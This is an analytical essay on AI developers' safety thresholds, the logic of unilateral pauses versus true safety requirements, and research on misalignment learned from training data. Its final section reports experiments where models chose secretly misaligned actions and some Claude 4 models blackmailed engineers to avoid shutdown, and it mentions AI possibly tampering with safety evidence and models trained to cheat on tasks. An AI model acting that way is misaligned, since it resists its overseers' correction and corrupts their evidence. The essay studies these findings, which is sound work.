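A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely to follow. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at twice the pace would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

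In the industry-wide column, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument for three things:

- Nobody, including a team with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's models or stealing them.
- Insiders with the highest level of access will get no significant help towards causing such harm. The controls have to restrain even the chief executive.
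- The models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training, or are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Anthropic thinks the protection against theft would probably mean Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against state-level thieves. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the argument and may be able to tamper with the evidence, so it recommends very high standards of evidence at this stage.

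The company column for the same threshold lists work to be done rather than results to be achieved. Anthropic will fund ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will report on all this and have at least one independent expert review the reports. In that respect the column resembles SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard.

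*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed before its public share sale. On 9 November 2026, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

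At first, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. It had already finished some of the work in the company column. It launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it outdid the paid outsiders on 6 October, at least for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. On 19 November it sold its shares, raising more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as a voluntary start on the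 laws he wants.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy obliged Anthropic to do any of this. The duty to delay depends on a judgement about competitors, and the company is free to pause even when it has no duty to. Anthropic also promised to make the three-part argument on reaching the threshold only if one of the competitor conditions applies.

Anthropic may also have crossed the threshold some time ago. The evaluator METR had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned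 towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. So the pace of progress is a fact that people can measure, though badly, but Anthropic picked the factor of two, and no natural boundary separates it from 1.97.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI has a similar document, its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

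OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old one in one respect, because Anthropic's could have applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. The two are alike in that OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may lower them, whereas Anthropic now does the reverse.

By the fourth question, then, OpenAI's safeguards are rules. But the condition about overall risk is a useful one, and it is a factual claim that OpenAI could get wrong. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is much less useful, because being more careful than the most careless company in the industry is compatible with any level of danger. If that company lowers its safeguards again, the minimum for OpenAI also falls.

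Judging each change by how much it adds to the total risk also has a known weakness. Suppose ten companies each relax their safeguards enough to raise the risk of a disaster by half a percentage point, and each decides that this isn't meaningful. Together they have added about five points without any of them breaking its rule.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement mixes the two readings more neatly than either company's policy. It sets two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

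The prohibition is a rule, because governments would have to enact it and could repeal it. The signatories want both conditions met before any repeal, but a government could keep the ban even then without contradicting them.

Scientific consensus, which looks like the factual half of the standard, is a fact about scientists. It stands in for the fact people care about, which is whether the system will kill them. Scientists could agree that a system is safe and be wrong. They could also fail to agree about a safe system, and the ban would stay even though lifting it would not be dangerous. The great advantage of using consensus is that people can check whether scientists agree before anybody builds the system. Consensus is a weaker stand-in if most of the scientists who understand the systems work for the companies that want to build them.

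Someone would have to decide how much agreement counts as broad. In any other field, most people would call 90% agreement among experts a broad consensus. But if 90% thought an AI system safe and 10% expected it to kill everyone, Compton's limit of three in a million would rule the system out unless the dissenters were almost certainly mistaken. As Davis argued, scientists have no special authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

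Public support doesn't show how the machine will behave, though it might seem to supply that authority. If voters turned against superintelligence after a scandal, the ban would have to stay, and if an advertising campaign won them over, one of the two obstacles to lifting it would disappear. This condition is absurd if the whole statement is read as a claim about what survival requires, but it makes sense as a claim about who is entitled to take a risk on everybody's behalf.

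One condition can be met without the other, which is a reason to keep both. If scientists agreed that a system had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the public might still refuse it, and the signatories would back the public. If the public were keen but scientists were alarmed, the signatories would back the scientists. If one country ignored the ban, its rivals would feel pressure to drop theirs, but scientists would know no more about whether the system was controllable.

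### Presenting a choice as a finding

People can misuse a mixed standard by passing off the choice in it as science. The law professor Wendy Wagner named this problem in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). She argued that American agencies exaggerated science's role in their limits on toxic substances, and so avoided answering for the policy decisions behind them.

The opportunity arises because the scientific evidence is often not enough to determine a limit. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of testing whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the annual limit for people at the time, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Doing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice. Nobody will run that experiment, so scientists extrapolate from high doses, and regulators have to choose how. By Wagner's account,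 agencies then present the resulting limit as a scientific finding. Some officials do this on purpose, because judges tend to defer to technical expertise and members of the public who might object to a value judgement feel unqualified to object to a calculation. Others don't notice that the choice went beyond the evidence.

American air pollution law makes the two readings easy to mix. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to set national limits that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. "Requisite" means "required". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles, and industry groups sued.

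The agency treated ozone as having no threshold, so that any amount above zero might harm somebody. On that assumption, the science supports the idea that less ozone is better, but doesn't explain why the limit should be 0.08 parts per million instead of 0.07 or 0.09. A federal appeals court complained that the agency had left itself free to choose any level from zero up to just below the concentrations of London's killer fog.

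The Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "requisite" means sufficient but not more than necessary, and that Congress may leave an agency that much discretion. The Court also held that the agency can't consider what its limits will cost. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that the law doesn't require removing all risk, and that what is requisite can depend on how much of a given risk people ordinarily tolerate.

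Breyer's reading makes the choice explicit. But the agency can't cite cost, the most obvious reason for stopping at 0.08, so it has to explain its stopping point in terms of health. Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argued in *Shifting Sands* (2004) that the agency had used science to hide a policy judgement it never properly explained.

An AI company could do the same with a capability threshold. If it announces that its model "has not reached the threshold", it is comparing the model to a line that it drew and can redraw, although the announcement sounds like a measurement of safety.

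### Treating a physical limit as negotiable

The opposite mistake is to negotiate over a fact as if it were a rule someone had set. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, discussed the next morning's launch of *Challenger* with NASA by telephone. Freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal in time. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous flight.

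NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, said Thiokol was making up new launch rules the night before a launch and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, during which one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to vote.

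Mulloy was partly right. No rule set 53°F as a minimum for the joints. The number marked the limit of Thiokol's experience, not a temperature at which rubber fails, and the people on the call had the authority to adopt it as a rule or reject it. But they were really discussing whether the joints would seal in the cold, and their decision could not change that.

The engineers also presented weaker evidence than they could have. They had seen the worst damage on the coldest flight, but they had also seen some on a flight at 75°F, so the pattern looked weak. They hadn't shown the flights without any damage. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at all the flights together, it found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to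 prove that the joint would fail, and couldn't. The burden of proof had moved from the people who wanted to launch to the people who didn't, which was also a choice, though nobody on the call announced it.

*Challenger* launched with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used records of the earlier flights to estimate the risk the managers had accepted. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced it to about 2%, still more than five times the crew risk NASA now accepts for a whole mission.

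## Why refusing a true requirement cannot lower risk and refusing a rule can

When Thiokol's managers withdrew their recommendation against launching Challenger, the joints stayed just as cold. Many people in the AI industry now say that a strict standard can make the world more dangerous, because careful companies obey it and careless ones don't. They may well be right if the standard is only a rule. But if survival requires meeting it, refusing it can't lower the risk, or at least not by much.

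Suppose the council changes the height limit on a low bridge's sign from 3.8 metres to 3. Vans that still fit underneath now detour through a village, and one of them runs somebody over. Restoring the old sign would make the roads safer, but no council vote can let a lorry taller than the beam pass safely under the bridge.

### The argument in steps

Total risk is the chance that anybody's system causes a catastrophe. Unlike conditional risk, it depends on who builds and what they build. The argument runs like this:

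1. A rule affects the risk only by changing what people do: who builds a system, when they build it and how.
2. Setting a rule aside can therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on what people do once the rule has gone.
3. If survival requires condition S, then building a system of kind K without S carries a risk of at least h, whether or not anyone agrees.
4. Disbelieving the requirement therefore leaves the conditional risk where it was.
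5. Setting the requirement aside means that somebody builds a K system without S, so the total risk is then at least h.
6. The total risk was at most 100% to begin with, so setting the requirement aside can lower it by at most 1 − h.

The step about disbelief is the easiest to attack, because a developer who thinks a system is deadly will take more care with it. But the extra care produces a different system, perhaps one that meets S, and doesn't make a system without S any less dangerous.

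The requirement also covers only K systems. A company's own rule may cover much weaker models too, just as the bridge sign stops some lorries that would fit. A company that relaxes that part of its rule hasn't refused the requirement.

### Who builds when a careful company stops

Anthropic gave a version of the backfire argument as its reason for no longer promising to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the combined risk from all developers is what matters for society. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but one that holds back alone may achieve nothing or make things worse. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

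Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. His *responsible scaling policy v3* quotes METR's original warning that they could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. METR suggested an exception that would let a developer carry on if the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

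Anthropic was still making this point in June 2026, when the newspaper Dawn quoted it as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

How much a pause changes depends on how close the competitors are. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei therefore calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives their median estimate as two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. So a six-week pause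 may use up a good part of a company's lead while barely delaying dangerous capabilities.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the standard comparison of AI labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would rather that both held back than that neither did, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Karnofsky rejects the comparison. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see anyone else's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If those companies don't want a joint halt either, an offer to pause if they do gives them no reason to stop.

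In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field.

### Research that a pause can cost

Anthropic also worries that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, because researchers need powerful AI to study its faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models.

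The leading models also do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored success from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of agents running on Claude reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, a safety team without the best models would be at a disadvantage.

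A company that pauses keeps the models it has already built but loses the newer ones it would have made. How much that matters depends on how long it stops and how fast its rivals move. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent the time on alignment. A pause that everyone joins would give researchers that time, but if only the company doing the most safety research paused, the field could end up with less of that research.

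### Reasons not to look

A rule can also discourage people from finding out how dangerous their systems are. Karnofsky knew that Anthropic's old policy would force a pause or slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

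Karnofsky also describes how an unreachable target affected Anthropic's work. People generally took the next level of the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought the company couldn't achieve within two years without something close to a pause. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level on RAND's security scale as "currently not possible". Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The earlier security push had already focused on a few measures, notably limits on how much data could leave the company's network, and Karnofsky worries that routine security suffered.

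A physical limit doesn't create these incentives. A driver has a reason to understate his lorry's height to avoid a fine, but he wants to know it to the centimetre to avoid hitting a beam.

After the automatic pause was removed, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for AI research. That fits Karnofsky's view that people report danger more honestly when the consequences for them are milder. But it's one announcement, and it may have come months late.

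### What the old rule was doing

The rule lowered some risks as well. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks that without the rule, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He isn't sure it was worth all the effort. Within a few months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

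Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but they see drawbacks to dropping the promise to pause. The promise discouraged releasing a model without adequate safeguards, since doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. A real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and might have spurred governments and companies to solve the collective action problem. They don't expect the same effect from a report that admits an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues more broadly that the worry about less cautious rivals ignores many other effects a pause could have.

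Karnofsky replies to the argument about the signal that, in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would have made Anthropic look deluded, energised its rivals and helped them raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice, but he has little confidence that anyone could write down the right circumstances in advance.

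Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They concluded that honesty about this was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. If they are right, the old rule worked mainly through fear of embarrassment, and removing it changed less than the wording suggests.

They also argued that a company that sees collective action as the core problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation to control the pace of AI development.

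The two sides disagree about how competitors, investors and governments would react, and those reactions decide whether a rule does good or harm. Measuring how dangerous Anthropic's models are therefore could not settle the argument.

### Two developers

Suppose there are two developers, a careful one that obeys the standard if it is in force and a careless one that builds regardless.

In the first example, the standard is only a rule. If the careful developer builds a system that doesn't meet it, that system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careless developer's system has a 20% chance if it is the only one, but 8% if the careful developer is also building and can share its safety methods, set an example and help with defence.

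If the careful developer obeys the rule, the total risk is 20%. If it sets the rule aside, people avoid catastrophe only if both systems turn out harmless. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4%, so the total risk is 12.6%, more than a third lower than under the rule.

The improvement comes entirely from the careful developer's influence on the careless one. If that influence lowered the careless developer's risk only to 16%, the total risk without the rule would be 20.2%, slightly higher than with it.

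There is some evidence of this kind of influence. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. He also points out that Anthropic draws others into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race for better safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A careful developer's presence could therefore raise the careless one's risk.

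The result also depends on the careless developer being certain to build. If there is only a 30% chance that it will, obeying the rule leaves a total risk of 6%, while setting it aside leaves 7.3%. The two choices are equally risky at a chance of about 40%.

Now suppose the standard states a true requirement, and any system that fails to meet it has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer's example no longer helps, unless it leads the careless one to meet the requirement. If the careful developer holds back, the total risk is 95%. If it builds too, the chance that both systems turn out harmless is 0.05 × 0.05, and the total risk rises to 99.75%.

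The risk rises by less than five percentage points, but the chance of escaping catastrophe falls by a factor of twenty, from 5% to 0.25%. If the careful developer thinks its safety research could help the careless one meet the requirement, it should do that research on weaker systems, because building its own K system without S brings a 95% risk by itself.

These sums treat the two systems' failures as independent. Two systems with the same flaws would tend to fail together, so the total risk with both would be closer to 95%, but still no lower than if the careful developer had held back.

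### The most that refusal can gain

The limit on the gain doesn't depend on the example. Let R₁ be the total risk if the careful developer obeys the standard, and R₂ the total risk if it sets the standard aside and builds a K system without S. If the factual claim is true, R₂ is at least h. R₁ is a probability, so it is at most 1. Therefore

R₁ − R₂ ≤ 1 − h

This holds for any number of developers, whether or not their systems fail independently. It also follows that setting a true requirement aside can lower the total risk only if the risk was already above h while the careful developer was obeying it.

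With h at 99.9%, refusing the requirement can raise the chance of survival by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and with h at 95%, by at most five points. So the claim that refusing a true requirement can't lower risk is exact only as h approaches 1. Someone who expected a 0.1% chance of survival under the standard might still think a 5% chance, fifty times higher, was worth the gamble.

Refusing a true requirement can lower risk much more when the requirement is weak. Suppose h is 30%, and the careless developer's system would carry a 90% risk on its own. The careful developer's influence could lower that to 30%, but no further while the system lacks S. If the careful developer also builds a system with a 30% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Refusing the requirement has then cut the risk from 90% to 51%, even though the requirement is true.

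| Case | Total risk if the careful developer obeys | Total risk if both build |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is only a rule | 20% | 12.6% |
| Weak requirement, h = 30% | 90% | 51% |
| Strong requirement, h = 95% | 95% | 99.75% |

The bound also limits how much the careful developer can reduce risk by obeying. If the careless developer will build without S whatever the careful one does, the total risk is at least h, so obeying can reduce it by at most 1 − h. People who believe the strong claim therefore need a rule that stops the careless developer, and should put little faith in one that binds only the careful developer.

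### What "the rule backfires" takes for granted

Anyone who argues that dropping a strict standard would make the world much safer must believe that a system that doesn't meet it has a good chance of being harmless. People who hold the strong factual claim deny this, so the backfire argument assumes they are wrong and can't count as evidence against them. They may still be wrong, but showing that would take evidence about AI systems, not about how competing companies behave.

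Karnofsky acknowledges the assumption, writing that he does not model the situation with Coral's logistic success curve, on which disaster is almost certain unless people take dramatically better precautions than anyone is on course for. He hopes to reduce the risk a little at a time. Given that view of the danger, his objections to a unilateral pause make sense.

Amodei thinks the risk from AI isn't fixed but depends heavily on how people build it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. People who believe the strong claim also say the risk depends on how people build AI, and that it would fall if developers achieved S. They disagree with Amodei about how much better developers would have to do, and about whether anyone is close.

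He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So he accepts that his case for staying in the race depends on a fact about AI. His concern about authoritarian states building AI first depends on the same fact. If the risk without S is close to 100% for everybody, it makes almost no difference which country builds the system.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He believes that even the best safety practices Anthropic's race might produce would be woefully inadequate, so spreading them is not worth encouraging every company to race towards superintelligence.

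Lifland disputes Amodei's optimism more specifically. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Its forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback is also a backfire argument, and it makes sense only if winning the race slowly gives a real chance of survival, which it would hardly do if h were 99.9%.

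Many people don't know whether the strong claim is true. We can include that uncertainty in the two-developer example by assigning some probability to the version with a 95% requirement and the rest to the version in which the standard is only a rule. If the careless developer is certain to build, the careful one lowers the total risk by obeying only if the probability that the requirement is real is above 61%. The threshold is that high because obeying lowers the risk by less than five points if the requirement is real and raises it by more than seven if it isn't.

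The threshold drops quickly if the careless developer might not build:

| Chance that the careless developer builds | Probability of the strong claim above which obeying is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% |

With these numbers, a developer that gives the strong claim a one in five chance of being true should not build if there is a one in five chance that its careless rival won't build either.

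## Cases that seem to break the argument

In the two-developer example, whether the careful developer should build depends partly on how likely it thinks the strong claim is to be true. A developer that wants to build can therefore get the answer it wants by becoming more sceptical of the claim, which seems to imply that disbelieving a requirement makes AI safer.

### A requirement that isn't true

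Philosophers distinguish a person's credence that something will happen, meaning how confident the person is, from its chance, the physical probability that it will. *Probability and Chance*, an encyclopedia entry, uses a hurricane to show that expecting one isn't the same as believing that its physical probability is high. A forecaster might be 70% confident that a hurricane will hit a town, then find that a faulty instrument had misled her and lower her confidence to 20%. The town is no safer than before, but she has learned that it was in less danger than she thought.

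The philosopher David Lewis described how the two are connected in his Principal Principle of 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* writes in roughly this form:

C(p | Ch(p) = x and E) = x

C is a rational person's credence, Ch is the chance, and E is whatever else the person knows, provided it bears on p only through p's chance. A forecaster who knows that the chance of p is 20% should be 20% confident in p, unless she has direct evidence of the outcome. The principle requires her credence to follow the chance and gives no way for the chance to follow her credence.

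Suppose a company believes that building without S carries a 95% risk, when the real risk is 5%. If it corrects the belief, its estimate falls by 90 points, but the real risk of building without S stays at 5%. The correction can still save lives, because the company may then repeal a rule that was doing harm. This doesn't contradict the argument, which limits only what people can gain by refusing a true requirement. But if the real risk had been 95%, the same change of mind would also have lowered the estimate by 90 points, and it would have felt just as much like a discovery.

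AI catastrophes may not have objective chances. Once someone has tossed a coin and covered it, it already shows heads or tails, and "50%" only describes the ignorance of people who haven't looked. A finished AI may be similar, since its goals are already fixed. In that case, all estimates of conditional risk are credences, and anyone can lower their own by becoming more optimistic. The argument therefore needs a figure that isn't just one person's opinion. It could use the share of catastrophes among many systems built in the same state, most of them hypothetical, because a developer's optimism doesn't change that share.

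Amodei rejects the picture of rolling "grim cosmic dice" because the people who build AI can change the odds. But they do so by building a different system, and judging an existing system more favorably doesn't change the odds.

### Harm done by believing it

A correct diagnosis of a serious illness can harm a patient if it leads him to stop eating, quit his job or refuse treatment. Believing that survival requires S can do similar harm. People who expect to fail may leave safety research or never start, and someone who thinks a laboratory is about to kill everyone may decide that violence against it is justified.

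According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Franzen thinks the resignation largely set off that month's public alarm about extinction. Within days, Hubinger had published his estimate and Amodei had called for a slower pace. The order of events doesn't prove causation, but a resignation can have effects beyond the loss of one researcher, and some may reduce the risk.

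Belief in the danger may also have helped to create it. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, links to a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who gave the best-known warning about building AGI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, partly by getting many people interested in it. He also wrote that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Another participant suggested *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 series of essays that urged America to stay ahead of China, as a prophecy that may have intensified the race.

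Critics also object that talk of doom leaves out other harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing everyone. These may be good reasons to focus more on other harms, but they aren't evidence about whether an unaligned superintelligence would be deadly.

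The harm can raise the total risk without changing any conditional risk. Suppose a system without S carries a 95% risk, a system with S carries a 5% risk, and developers have a 20% chance of achieving S. The total risk is then 77%. If half the safety researchers despair and leave, and the chance of achieving S falls to 10%, the total risk rises to 86%. The requirement is as true after they leave as it was before. If the requirement were false, and the risk were 5% with or without S, the departures would not change the total risk, but the researchers would still have given up their careers needlessly.

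The argument needs a qualification, because disbelieving a true requirement can lower the total risk if the belief was making people behave badly. But the researchers in this example could go back to work without giving up their true belief that S is necessary. They despaired because they also believed that nobody could achieve S in time, which is a separate and often much less certain claim. Someone who thinks S is necessary and still achievable has a strong reason to work on it.

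### Warnings in the training data

A patient who hears that a pill causes headaches sometimes gets a headache from it, even if it contains only sugar. The belief causes the illness itself, not just bad decisions about it. AI systems could similarly come to behave as people expect, because they learn from what people write.

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes many stories in which machines lie, seize power or kill people, as well as serious articles predicting that real machines will. In post-training, developers train the model to behave as they want.

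Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* in March 2025 under his online name, TurnTrout. He suggested that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then have a large company try the best ones.

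Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed but asked for a prominent disclaimer because he expected people to use the idea to attack anyone who warned about AI. Turner at first found the request too defensive. He then added a note that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of other words. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him describing the effect as still "pretty hypothetical".

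Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version saw ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out text about AI using a list of blocked terms, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

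The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 back to see whether any effect would spread. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

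| What the model learned from | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AIs had a far larger effect than stories about misaligned ones. Adding the misaligned stories raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on questions the stories covered and not at all on others. Random guessing would produce misaligned answers 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text did not clearly favor them. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as alarming material, so the 14-point drop doesn't show how much of the problem comes from warnings like Yudkowsky's.

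Post-training weakened the effects but did not erase them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained with the good stories. After post-training, the model that had seen extra bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But adding the bad stories only near the end of pretraining did produce lasting increases in misalignment.

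The study's models were far smaller than the leading ones, and each version came from a single expensive training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary across repeated runs. The models chose between two printed options, which is very different from acting over weeks with real tools. The study also left out the kinds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the leading companies now rely on.

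Anthropic found evidence in a much larger model. In tests with invented scenarios, some of its Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training, mostly on ordinary chats, had not adequately covered situations where the model acts by itself. They think the model therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories of admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

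Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that every main Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, partly because of several other changes to training. It also says that the company's checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude, and that the methods may stop working as models become more capable.

These results count against part of AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and noted that Claude 4 behaves like a helpful assistant, not like the Terminator. It also described an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but simple post-training removed most of the effect. A reader replied that a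 model might still fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training hadn't covered. Kutasov and colleagues later concluded something close to this about the same family of models.

The group's practical advice holds up better. One more article adds very little to the total amount of text, and if the effect is real, companies can clean the data or add a million stories of AIs cooperating with people. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good stories worked much better than removing the AI material, which is the closest equivalent to everyone keeping quiet. Many of the good stories also discuss the danger, since they describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. A commenter on Turner's post argued that if raw text can produce misaligned AI, people need to know, and they can't find out without discussing misaligned AI.

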